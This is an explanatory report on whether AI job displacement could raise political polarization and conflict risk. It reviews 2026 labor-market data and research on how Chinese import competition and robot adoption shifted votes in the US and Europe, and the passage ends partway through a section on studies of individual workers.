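# Will AI job losses raise political polarization and the risk of international conflict?

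## What is being asked, and where AI and jobs stand

Machines and foreign competitors have taken over people's work many times, and economists and political scientists have measured some of what followed in politics. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question again, this time largely for office work. If software takes over a large share of it, will the countries where that happens become more divided, and more likely to fight one another? The worry depends on a chain of causes:

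- AI displaces workers. Displacement means the loss of a job, or of the demand for a kind of work, because a machine or a foreign producer now does it.
- Displacement changes how people vote and what they think of opponents, immigrants and foreign countries.
- Those votes and attitudes change who governs, or what the existing government does.
- The new policies, or unrest at home, change the risk of conflict between states.

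Each of these steps can be plausible while the conclusion remains unlikely. To illustrate with invented numbers for one country over ten years, suppose there is an 80% chance that AI displaces a large number of workers. If it does, there is a 60% chance that voters swing toward nationalist parties. If they swing, there is a 50% chance that nationalist policy follows, and if it follows, a 20% chance that the country enters an armed confrontation it would otherwise have avoided. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or just under 5%.

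Each number is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened, so the numbers can be multiplied. Errors also compound. If the true value of each is a quarter lower, the result drops from 4.8% to about 1.5%. But the estimate covers only one route to conflict. Unrest might tempt a leader into a confrontation abroad without any nationalist party winning anything, which would add to the total probability. A 5% chance is also not small when the event is armed conflict and dozens of countries face the same shock.

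### Polarization, populism, nationalism and war

Polarization has two common meanings. *Ideological polarization* is growing distance between the policy positions of parties, politicians or voters. *Affective polarization* is growing dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties. Voters can come to dislike the other side more even if their disagreements over policies such as taxes haven't grown.

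*Populism* is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite, and has left-wing and right-wing forms. The *radical right* is a narrower group of parties that combine nationalism and opposition to immigration with distrust of liberal institutions such as independent courts. *Nationalism* puts the nation's interests and identity ahead of other loyalties. *Economic nationalism* is support for tariffs, closed borders and national control of the economy against foreign competition.

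A country can become more populist without becoming more polarized. Italy's Five Star Movement campaigned against the whole political class and refused to place itself on the left or the right. It governed with the right-wing League from 2018 and with the center-left Democratic Party from 2019. Italian politics had become more populist, but the party's coalitions with both sides are poor evidence that left and right had moved apart.

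In a *militarized dispute*, one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another, up to and including war. Researchers usually reserve the word *war* for fighting that kills at least 1,000 combatants within a year, so most militarized disputes are not wars. Nationalism need not lead to either. In the 1930s, for example, the US Congress raised tariffs steeply and then passed neutrality laws meant to keep the country out of foreign wars. A study that links job losses to radical-right votes therefore doesn't show that job losses lead to polarization or war, which would take further evidence.

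### Exposure, fear and loss

Exposure to a shock, fear of losing a job and actually losing one are easy to confuse, and most studies measure only one of them.

Exposure measures how far a shock could affect a person, occupation or place, whether or not anyone has lost a job. For AI, researchers typically list the tasks in each occupation and rate how susceptible they are to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An accountant in a highly exposed occupation may lose her job, keep it and work faster, or notice very little. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, ranked US occupations by exposure and tracked their employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed 40% of occupations, employment grew by about 10%.

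Fear of AI at work is far more common than job cuts attributed to it. In October 2026 the retirement company TIAA reported that 40% of the people it surveyed, and 51% of Gen Z respondents, saw AI in the workplace as a threat to their retirement plans, according to Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. In the first ten months of the year, employers named AI as a reason for 121,401 announced job cuts, fewer than one for every thousand Americans in work. Fear this widespread can affect politics well before the job losses happen. Opposition to AI data centers, partly driven by worry about jobs, was already an issue in the 2026 midterm elections.

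Actual loss is the hardest of these to count. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. The tally covers only cuts for which a company named AI as the reason, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Employers also have a motive to overstate AI's role. Kate Fortmueller, who studies film and television labor at Georgia State University, told Cameron that chief executives often seem to use AI as a convenient excuse for cuts they wanted anyway. The monthly count is also erratic. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and for 1,265 in October.

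Election studies that compare exposed and unexposed districts include the votes of people who kept their jobs but saw a neighbor lose one, or who only worried. Researchers miss both groups if they follow individuals through a layoff instead.

### The labor market in late 2026

In November 2026, the latest month with official figures, US employers cut 6,000 jobs on net, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. The government also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier estimates for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025, according to the labor economist Berger (*BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, 2026).

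Part of the explanation is immigration. With almost no net immigration the workforce hardly grows, so the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The economist Dean Baker put average growth over the last three months at 47,000 jobs a month, and by most estimates that is enough, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). A low unemployment rate could still hide displacement if people who had lost hope of finding work stopped looking, since the rate leaves them out, and the share of adults in the labor force did slip to 61.8%. But the share of people of prime working age who have a job held at 80.7%, by Berger's figures, which tells against any large hidden loss. (Prime working age conventionally starts at 25, so that check is blind to the youngest workers.)

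Goldman Sachs economists reached a similar conclusion in their outlook for 2027. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 2026 began with fears of an AI-driven layoff wave, but the layoff rate stayed historically low. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, about 1% of payrolls. Goldman's figure of 208,000 AI layoffs over 42 months averages roughly 5,000 a month. The bank expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last through 2027 and AI displacement to have a larger impact in the years after.

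Its reason for expecting a delay is the business cycle. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Firms seem to put off automation layoffs until a downturn and then not rehire. Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank does not predict a recession for 2027.

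The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains the low layoffs differently. He argues that as AI shrinks the core tasks of a job, the work of checking and supervising grows, so the job changes but survives. Low layoffs during an expansion fit his account and Goldman's equally well. Only a downturn would distinguish between them, so the 2026 figures are weak evidence about, say, 2030.

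People who lose work to AI appear to need about five weeks longer to find a new job, and workers aged 35 and older are hit hardest, according to Goldman research reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). AI also creates some jobs, at least for now. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers has been 319,000 above trend since 2022, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

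### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known sign of an AI effect on jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They find no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to the less exposed occupations, young workers' employment in the more exposed ones fell by about 19%, compared with 15% as of July 2025.

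Little of this decline came from layoffs. Firms hired young workers into exposed occupations at a lower rate, but those already employed left or lost their jobs less often than before. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use it more as an aid.

It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused, and the economists present their numbers as descriptive. Employment in more and less exposed occupations was already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which leans toward big firms, than in national surveys. Education is the most serious difficulty. In one regression, employment of young workers fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When the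 economists control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference halves to 9 points and is only marginally significant. That could mean that something other than AI is hurting young graduates. It could also mean very little, because graduate jobs are the ones AI can do, so controlling for education removes part of the effect the regression is meant to isolate. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the economists' own summary of the revision, says that they do not regard any single study as definitive.

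A second study, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. It used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August, when new graduates are looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including those who said they wanted a job but were not officially unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

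The two results are compatible. A graduate who cannot get a programming job and takes one in a less exposed occupation widens the first gap but does not appear in the second. In the ADP data, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss. So the evidence suggests that certain careers have become harder to enter, probably in part because of AI, but it does not show mass joblessness among the young.

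This kind of job loss is unfamiliar in politics. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, contrasts AI's diffuse effects with the factory closures that devastated particular towns in the industrial Midwest. When a firm never advertises a job, no plant closes and no workers picket, and the person who would have been hired may not know whom to blame.

### What AI can do, and what that leaves open

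Employment has changed slowly while AI has changed very fast. One measure that comes close to real work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It consists of 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, most bought from freelancers who had done them for pay. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its result as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

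In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. A model that the AI company Anthropic released on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) scored 41.3%, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That is more than 16 times the best score thirteen months earlier. The other models with scores in that table range from 17.9% to 21.3%.

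The 41.3% figure is the share of projects that the AI agent completed acceptably, not the share of remote jobs that AI can take. The projects cover 23 of the 64 kinds of work listed on the freelance platform Upwork, and Mazeika and colleagues left out anything that required physical labor or dealing with other people, which fill much of an ordinary working week. A job also involves a long series of such projects, as well as finding out what the client wants. And if only about four in ten of an agent's projects are acceptable, somebody still has to identify which ones. Even where AI does a task well and cheaply, the lower price may lead customers to order more of it, so employment in the trade could rise or fall.

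Firms also have to adopt AI before it can displace anyone. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's count, based on Census Bureau data, that 25% of US workplaces used AI in late 2026 and another 28% expected to within six months. US unemployment fell over the same thirteen months in which the index score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%.

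## How competition from Chinese imports changed votes

AI has displaced few workers so far, so evidence on how displacement affects elections has to come from earlier shocks. Researchers have studied the *China shock* especially closely. The term refers to the rapid rise of Chinese manufactured exports, which was strongest from the 1990s to about 2010, and its effects on competing workers. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and American makers of furniture, clothing, toys and electronics cut jobs or closed. The episode is closer to an experiment than most economic changes are, because the imports hit some industries very hard and others hardly at all, and the vulnerable industries were clustered in particular places.

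### How the shift-share design works

A researcher who simply compares towns that lost factories with towns that didn't will go wrong, because whatever made the factories close (poor schools, say) may also have changed how people vote. A *shift-share design* does not use the town's own losses. It predicts each place's shock from its earlier mix of industries and the later change in each industry across the whole country. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, use this formula:

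> exposure of a place = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local employment at the start) × (the national growth in Chinese import penetration in that industry)

An industry's growth in import penetration is the rise in US imports of its products from China, divided by US spending on those products before the boom.

Alder and Birch are two invented towns where 12% of workers are in manufacturing. Alder has 10% in furniture and 2% in paper, and Birch has the reverse. Americans spend $50 billion a year on furniture, and imports of it from China rise by $4 billion, so import penetration grows by 8 percentage points. They spend $100 billion on paper products, and imports of those from China rise by $1 billion, or 1 point.

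- Alder's exposure is 0.10 × 8 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.82 points.
- Birch's exposure is 0.02 × 8 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.26 points.

Alder and Birch have equally large manufacturing sectors, but Alder is about three times as exposed to Chinese imports. The researcher tests whether votes changed differently in the two towns, and makes the same comparison across hundreds of real places.

However, imports also depend on American demand. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture from everyone, so Chinese imports and jobs in Alder rise together, which makes the imports look harmless. Autor and colleagues therefore use an *instrumental variable*, an outside source of variation used to separate the effect of a shock from other local causes. They recalculate each place's exposure using China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, and local employment shares from ten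 years earlier. If Chinese furniture sales surged in those countries too, the cause was probably in China, where reforms had made factories more productive. They then relate votes only to the part of each place's exposure that China's sales to the other countries predict.

The design assumes that China's export growth across industries was unrelated to anything else that was changing votes in the places that specialized in those industries. The main criticism is that these places already differed from others. American furniture making, for example, was concentrated in the South, where white voters had been moving toward the Republicans for decades. If Alder is in North Carolina and Birch is in Wisconsin, the formula may count a shift that was coming anyway as an effect of Chinese imports.

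Comparing towns can show how imports affected votes if either of two conditions holds. One is that towns' starting mix of industries has nothing to do with later changes in their politics except through imports, which is hard to believe of furniture towns. The other is that the growth of imports across industries was as good as random, even if the towns differed. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same shock, relies on the second condition because the timing and intensity of import growth varied so much between industries. Researchers have also checked whether the places later hit by Chinese imports were already changing differently from other places. Most of these checks found no sign of this, which is reassuring, but they can't rule out some other change that began when the imports did.

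### American elections

For the election study, Autor and colleagues matched local labor markets to the 432 congressional districts on the US mainland. They measured the growth of import competition from 2002 to 2010 and followed House elections until 2016. The results up to 2010 are the cleanest, since states redrew nearly every district before the 2012 election. They placed politicians on a left-right scale based on their donors, so a candidate whose donors also fund staunch conservatives counts as conservative. They also used presidential votes by county and television ratings from roughly 100,000 households.

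The coefficient column in the table shows the extra change for each additional percentage point of import penetration. The next column compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. The last column divides each estimate by its standard error, and a value of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Outcome | Coefficient | More exposed versus less exposed place | Estimate ÷ standard error |
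|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout of registered voters, 2002–2010 | 5.3 | +2.6 points | 2.7 |
| Republican share of the House vote, 2002–2010 | −1.1 | −0.5 points | −0.2 |
| Chance that a Republican wins the House seat, 2002–2010 | 24.1 | +11.8 points | 2.0 |
| Chance that a conservative Republican wins it, 2002–2010 | 29.9 | +14.6 points | 1.9 |
| Donations from liberal donors, 2002–2010 | 71.0 | +35% | 2.3 |
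| Donations from moderate donors, 2002–2010 | 23.6 | +12% | 1.2 |
| Donations from conservative donors, 2002–2010 | 46.1 | +23% | 1.7 |
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience, 2004–2012 | 10.5 | +5 points | 2.0 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2008 | 1.6 | +0.9 points | 1.9 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2016 | 1.7 | +1.0 points | 1.9 |

Republicans became 12 percentage points more likely to win the House seat in an exposed district, even though they did not gain votes overall. Autor and colleagues suggest that this is because of where the party gained and lost votes. Its vote share appears to have risen in the 179 competitive districts, where extra votes could change the outcome, and fallen in safe Republican ones, where it could lose votes and still win. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because none of those changes in vote share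 is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Only some of the results in the table show polarization. Donations polarized, with liberal and conservative donors giving more in exposed districts while moderates' giving barely changed. The Fox News and presidential results show a move to the right with no matching move to the left. Autor and colleagues have no preferred explanation for the difference. They measured only ideological polarization, not affective polarization.

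An effect of one point on the presidential vote is small compared with the usual swings in American counties, but it can decide a close election. In a companion note from 2017, the same economists calculated that if the China shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have carried Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan and won the presidency. The calculation assumes that imports influenced the election only through local vote shares. The margins in those three states were also so thin that almost any other factor worth a point would have changed the result.

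### White and minority districts moved apart

Autor and colleagues then divided House winners into liberal Democrats, moderate Democrats, moderate Republicans and conservative Republicans. A winner counted as moderate if they would have been in the more centrist half of their party's House members in 2002. Across all exposed districts, only conservative Republicans gained. Moderate Democrats lost the most, and by 2016 their losses equaled 86% of the conservative Republicans' gain.

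The overall result combines opposite shifts in two groups of counties. In counties where most voting-age residents were non-Hispanic whites, import competition raised the chance that a conservative Republican would win. In counties where they were a minority, it raised the chance that a liberal Democrat would win. In this second group, from 2002 to 2016, a liberal Democrat's chance of winning rose by 21.5 percentage points in more exposed counties relative to less exposed ones, while a moderate Democrat's chance fell by 21.1 points. Moderate Democrats were the main losers in both groups.

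A seat changes parties when a conservative Republican replaces a moderate Democrat, but not when a liberal Democrat does. White people were also the majority in 370 of the 432 districts. As a result, the House had fewer moderates and more Republicans.

This split is weaker evidence than the overall results. Only about 60 districts had a non-white or Hispanic majority, and dividing data often enough will produce a striking difference by chance, as Autor and colleagues point out. In the majority-white counties, the gain for conservative Republicans falls just short of the usual significance threshold. But donations show the same pattern as the votes. In areas where white people were a minority, liberal donors gave more and conservative donors did not. The opposite movements in the two groups are also evidence against the idea that the formula merely reflected a national drift to the right.

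### Why the evidence is "strong though not definitive"

The strength of Autor and colleagues' findings comes from the range of evidence, since television viewing, donations, House seats and presidential votes all changed in places exposed to Chinese imports. They are cautious because more elections are needed to tell whether the shift lasts or proves "transitory and perhaps incidental." They also note that American politicians had been polarizing since the late 1970s, long before the China shock, so imports can at most have added to the trend.

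The estimates also call for caution because most are only borderline statistically significant and the timing of the effect is odd. Exposed districts were no more likely to elect Republicans in 2004, 2006 or 2008, even though the surge in imports was nearly over by 2008. The whole effect appeared in 2010, during a slow recovery from the financial crisis, when the Tea Party movement brought a wave of new conservatives into Congress. Lost factory jobs may have changed House elections only once a recession had made voters angrier and there was a movement for them to vote for.

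The criticism about southern furniture towns also has some merit. When the economists allow each region its own trend, the estimated effect on the presidential vote from 2000 to 2016 drops from 4.0 to 1.7, so regional trends accounted for more than half of the original estimate. But the same adjustment increases the estimated effect on Republican House victories, which is the opposite of what the criticism implies.

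In an earlier study, by contrast, Yi Che and co-authors found that between 1992 and 2010, counties more exposed to Chinese imports gave a growing share of their House votes to Democrats. In the working-paper version of the election study, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2016) object that many counties are split between several districts, so a county's vote share is a poor guide to who won, and that candidates of the same party can differ widely in ideology. Both objections are fair, but the published version of the election study found no Republican gain in House votes either. The disagreement is a reason not to assume that lost work automatically moves voters to the right, even within one country.

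### Western Europe, Britain and Germany

Europe experienced the same shock under different party systems, many of which allowed new nationalist parties to win seats. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2017) studied 76 parliamentary elections in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They used the same kind of formula to measure the shock in each of 198 regions as the growth in Chinese imports per worker. Their instrument was China's exports to the United States.

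Competition from Chinese imports grew quickly and affected some regions much more than others. Between 1989 and 1994, Chinese imports rose by 90 euros per worker in the median region. Between 2001 and 2006, they rose by 443 euros per worker there, compared with 141 in a region at the 10th percentile and 1,608 in one at the 90th. The size of the increase depended largely on what a region made. China's share of imported leather goods rose from 4% in 1989 to 23% in 2006, while its share of imported vehicles and other transport equipment stayed below 1%.

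Colantone and Stanig measured a region's politics by counting the nationalist and anti-nationalist statements in each party's manifesto and weighting the resulting scores by the party's local votes. They compared regions voting in the same national election, so differences between countries or election years can't explain the results. A stronger import shock raised support for nationalist and radical-right parties and moved the electorate as a whole to the right. The parties that gained often combined economic nationalism with free-market policies at home. Colantone and Stanig did not find the growth at both ends of the political spectrum that appeared in American donations.

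They also looked at individual voters, using the European Social Survey. Living in an exposed region affected the votes of people in services and the public sector about as much as everyone else's, even though competition from Chinese goods could not directly eliminate their jobs. Voters seem to have reacted to what was happening in their region and not only to their own losses. If so, counting only displaced workers would underestimate how many votes a shock can change.

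The European design is weaker than the American one in one respect, because it sorts manufacturing into 14 broad industries instead of nearly 400. The assumption that import growth was as good as random across industries is less convincing with 14 industries than with hundreds, because a few coincidences could drive the result.

In *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), Colantone and Stanig found that British regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more strongly to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum. The referendum gave every voter the same two options, which avoids one difficulty of studying party votes. Britain, like the United States, was hit hard, with a surge of Chinese imports and no comparable rise in its own exports. The vote came almost a decade after the steepest part of the surge.

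Germany, by contrast, exported a great deal to China, and its job losses were more limited. Even so, Christian Dippel and co-authors (2017) found that the far right gained more votes in German regions more exposed to trade with low-wage countries, according to a review of earlier work by Autor and colleagues. So a country can benefit from trade overall while import competition helps the far right in some of its regions. Colantone and Stanig, citing an earlier version of the German study and a study of France, add that the effect held only under certain conditions.

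### How long the damage lasted

These political effects might have been temporary if local economies had recovered within a few years. Economists expected a fairly quick recovery because, in the standard account, people who lose factory jobs move to another industry or city, so the economic harm is spread across the whole country and no single place bears much of it.

In *Places versus people*, Autor and colleagues used government employment records to follow American workers and local labor markets from 2000 to 2019. They compared places one standard deviation apart in exposure to Chinese imports, so their results, like those of the election studies, show differences between places and not the total effect on the country. By 2010 the more exposed places had lost additional manufacturing jobs equal to 0.8% of their initial working-age population. By 2019 the loss had grown to 1.4%, or about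 one manufacturing worker in seven. New jobs outside manufacturing offset only about 60% of the loss in the first decade.

After 2010 the exposed places added jobs quickly, mostly in health care, education, shops and restaurants. By 2019 total employment had grown more than in less exposed places, by an amount equal to 2.1% of the initial population. But the population had grown too. Almost two decades after China joined the World Trade Organization, the share of working-age adults with a job was still about one percentage point lower than in less exposed places, compared with 1.4 points lower in 2010.

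The new jobs went mostly to people who had not lost the old ones. Many were children in 2000, and many others were immigrants in their first American job. Women accounted for about three quarters of the additional employment. Employment of college graduates rose throughout, while employment of people without degrees fell steeply and did not return to parity until 2019. All of the relative growth was in industries that pay comparable workers less than average.

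Those who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 did worse than the places where they lived:

- Their employment rate was about one point lower by 2010 in exposed places. It then recovered most of the way.
- Workers from the better-paying manufacturing industries had regained their employment rate by 2019, though more of them now worked in lower-paying industries.
- Workers from the lower-paying manufacturing industries had made up only about half of their lost ground.
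- Even workers in the middle third of earnings who kept a manufacturing job became less likely to rise into the top third.

Manufacturing workers in exposed places also became less likely to take a job in another part of the country, the reverse of what the standard account predicts. Autor and colleagues suggest that falling local house prices may have given them more reason to stay. Newcomers changed the makeup of the workforce in these places. By 2019, the ratio of native-born white men without a degree to other workers had fallen by about 6%.

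This makes the election results harder to interpret, because a place's vote can change either because its residents change their minds or because different people live there. Immigrants who are not citizens cannot vote in federal elections, so the electorate of an exposed town can consist largely of long-standing residents even as newcomers join its workforce. Most of the newcomers arrived after 2010, and the Republican gains in House seats had already appeared by then, so migration is unlikely to explain how those gains began, though it could partly explain why they lasted.

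## How robots and computers changed votes

Chinese competition ruined whole manufacturing districts. But firms that adopt robots are usually doing well, as the economist Italo Colantone points out in Bocconi University's account of his automation research. A car plant may replace a welder with a robot and hire an engineer in the same month, and the welder and the engineer may vote at the same polling station. Comparing exposed places with unexposed ones, as most research on the China shock does, can therefore miss much of automation's political effects, so several of the best studies of robots and computers follow or compare individuals.

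### Measuring one person's exposure to robots

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. The most obvious measure of exposure, how easily a machine could do a person's current job, would miss some of the people robots have harmed. Someone who lost a factory job to a robot and now cleans a fast-food restaurant would count as safe, and an unemployed person would have no score. The measure would also miss a young man who would have gone to work in a car plant a generation earlier but never got the chance.

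The three researchers instead estimated what job each person would probably have held before the robots came. An earlier version of the study, *We Were the Robots* (2019), gives the fullest account of the calculation:

1. Labor surveys from the early 1990s show how age, sex, education and region predicted a person's occupation. The researchers use that pattern to give each later voter a probability of working in each occupation.
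2. They multiply each probability by a score between 0 and 1 for how easily machines could do that occupation, and add up the results. The sum is the person's vulnerability.
3. They multiply vulnerability by the growth of the country's robot stock over two years before the election.

> exposure of a person = (growth in the national robot stock) × the sum, over all occupations, of (probability of holding the occupation) × (its automatability)

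Karl and Anna are hypothetical 50-year-olds from the same region. Karl left school at 16, and Anna has a degree. Their region has only three occupations, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Occupation | Automatability | Karl's probability | Anna's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operator | 0.9 | 60% | 10% |
| Sales worker | 0.5 | 30% | 20% |
| Manager | 0.1 | 10% | 70% |

Karl's vulnerability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70, and Anna's, calculated the same way, is 0.26. If the country's robot stock grew by 10%, their exposures would be 0.070 and 0.026. The calculation does not use their current jobs.

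In the 2019 version, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (0.051) raised the probability of voting for a radical-right party by 2.8 percentage points. Karl's exposure is 0.044 higher than Anna's, so by this estimate he is about 2.4 points more likely to vote that way. For the 2021 article, Bocconi University gives a gap of 3.5 points between voters at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure, which is large given that the radical right's average support in the sample was only about 5%. But the size of the effect depends on how occupations are scored. When Anelli and colleagues replaced the expert-based scores with workers' own views of whether technology destroys jobs, the effect of one standard deviation fell to 1.3 points.

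A bigger difficulty is that Karl and Anna differ in more than their exposure to robots. National robot growth is the same for everybody in a given election, so differences in exposure between voters come entirely from their age, sex, education and region. People with little schooling may favor the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots, such as their views on authority. Anelli and colleagues tried to remove this influence by controlling for occupational class, basic values and attitudes to gay rights. The estimate fell by about a quarter and remained clearly significant. Those controls may also remove part of the robots' effect, because job insecurity can itself make people more authoritarian. The effect is probably real, but its size is less certain than the small standard errors suggest.

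People more exposed to automation were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy. In the 2019 version, parties that combined protectionism with right-wing economics gained from exposure, while the pro-trade left and the liberal right lost. Protectionist left-wing parties did not gain significantly. *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (Dolan, 2022) reports that the published article found more support for the radical left too, though the effect on the radical right was significantly stronger.

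### Why regional averages can hide the effect

If robots made half the voters in a region 4 points more likely to support the radical right and the other half 4 points less likely, the regional result would not change, and a researcher with only election returns would conclude that nothing had happened. Anelli and colleagues found clear signs of economic distress and political dissatisfaction when they compared individuals, but not when they compared regions. The effect on votes was easier to see across regions. In the 2019 version of their paper, one standard deviation more robot exposure in a region raised the radical right's share by 1.8 points.

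In West Germany, by contrast, counties with more investment in computers and software shifted toward the Greens and the Left party and away from the Christian Democrats and the far right. *How technological change affects regional voting patterns* (Schöll and Kurer, 2023) followed 324 counties from 1994 to 2017. Where firms adopted more robots or invested more in computers and software, routine and manufacturing jobs declined, but growth in services and skilled office work more than made up for the loss. The estimates of how robots affected votes are less precise. Robot growth in the average county added about 0.7 points to the Green vote, but when the paper accounted for computer investment, the effects of robots on every party were close to zero.

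Schöll and Kurer don't dispute that threatened workers move to the right, but they argue that the arrival of other voters outweighs this shift. Few factory workers retrained as professionals. Older ones retired, young people entered different occupations, and computer investment seems to have drawn skilled workers from elsewhere. The result is less reassuring for the country as a whole, because a graduate who moves to Munich and votes Green there no longer votes in the town she left.

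It also depends on the new jobs appearing, and in the United States they did not appear on the same scale. Anelli and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that each additional robot reduced employment in the local labor market by about six workers. Given these losses, if robots affect regional votes anywhere, they should do so in the United States.

### Robots and the 2016 US election

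Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared changes in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 across 3,108 American counties. They used a shift-share design like the one in the China studies, but replaced imports with the growth of robots per thousand workers from 2011 to 2015.

Without controls, Donald Trump's gain over the previous Republican candidate was 1.3 points larger in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots than in one at the 25th. With the full set of controls, and comparing only counties in the same state, the difference fell to about 0.4 points. It rose to about 0.9 when the researchers used each area's industries in 1980 as an instrument for its later exposure. They used this last estimate to calculate how the closest states would have voted if robot exposure had grown less. Positive numbers in the table are Trump's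 lead in percentage points.

| | Actual result | 10% less exposure | 75% less | 95% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Electoral votes, Trump to Clinton | 306–232 | 290–248 | 280–258 | 260–278 |

By this estimate, Hillary Clinton would have won the presidency only if robot adoption had nearly stopped, and only because she would have won Pennsylvania by a hundredth of a percentage point. If the true effect were a few percent smaller, Trump would have kept the state and the presidency. The choice of estimate matters even more. With the same controls but Frey and colleagues' estimate without an instrumental variable, only Michigan switches, and Trump wins by 290 electoral votes to 248.

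The instrument may also not isolate the effect of robots. It relies on how fast American industries adopted them, so it can also pick up the effects of anything else that happened to those industries. Carmaking uses more robots than any other industry, and Trump campaigned against the loss of car jobs to Mexico. The controls cover Chinese imports and the share of jobs that firms could move abroad, but not competition from Mexico specifically. Frey and colleagues tried a second instrument based on robot adoption in Europe, which would help with this problem. But with the full controls, it hardly predicted American exposure, and the resulting estimate of 6.8, with a standard error of 5.9, is too imprecise to be useful. In the study's favor, leaving out the 5% of counties with the highest exposure barely changed the estimates made without an instrument.

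The counterfactual also assumes that nothing else would have changed without the robots. Schöll and Kurer note that factories that don't automate may lose business to those that do and eventually close. Such closures would have been unlikely to help Clinton. Autor and colleagues' calculation for Chinese imports flipped the same three states, so it makes little sense to name either robots or China as the cause of Trump's victory. There is reasonable evidence that robots added something to Trump's vote, but only weak evidence that they decided the election.

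### Staying in a threatened job, and leaving it

None of these results separates people who have lost work from people who are afraid of losing it. An earlier study by Zhen Jie Im and co-authors (2019) comes closer. It covers 11 western European countries and matches each voter's current occupation to a risk of automation between 0 and 1. As the risk rises from 0 to 0.6, the probability of voting for the radical right rises by about 4 percentage points, and that of voting for a major center-right party falls by 16.

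A higher risk of automation raised radical-right voting most among people who said they were coping on their present income. The effect also appeared among those living comfortably, but not among those who found it difficult to get by. As their risk rose, people in the worst difficulty became less likely to vote for the main left-wing parties, mostly abstaining instead. The shift to the radical left among this group was small and not statistically significant.

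This evidence comes from a single point in time, and people who struggle financially may differ from those who cope in ways unrelated to automation. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) uses better data for this purpose, from surveys in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom that followed the same people over many years. Kurer could therefore track how support for parties changed when someone left a *routine job*, one made up mainly of tasks with fixed procedures, such as assembly or bookkeeping. He found that people became more supportive of conservative and right-wing populist parties while they stayed in these shrinking occupations, and that this support faded once they left.

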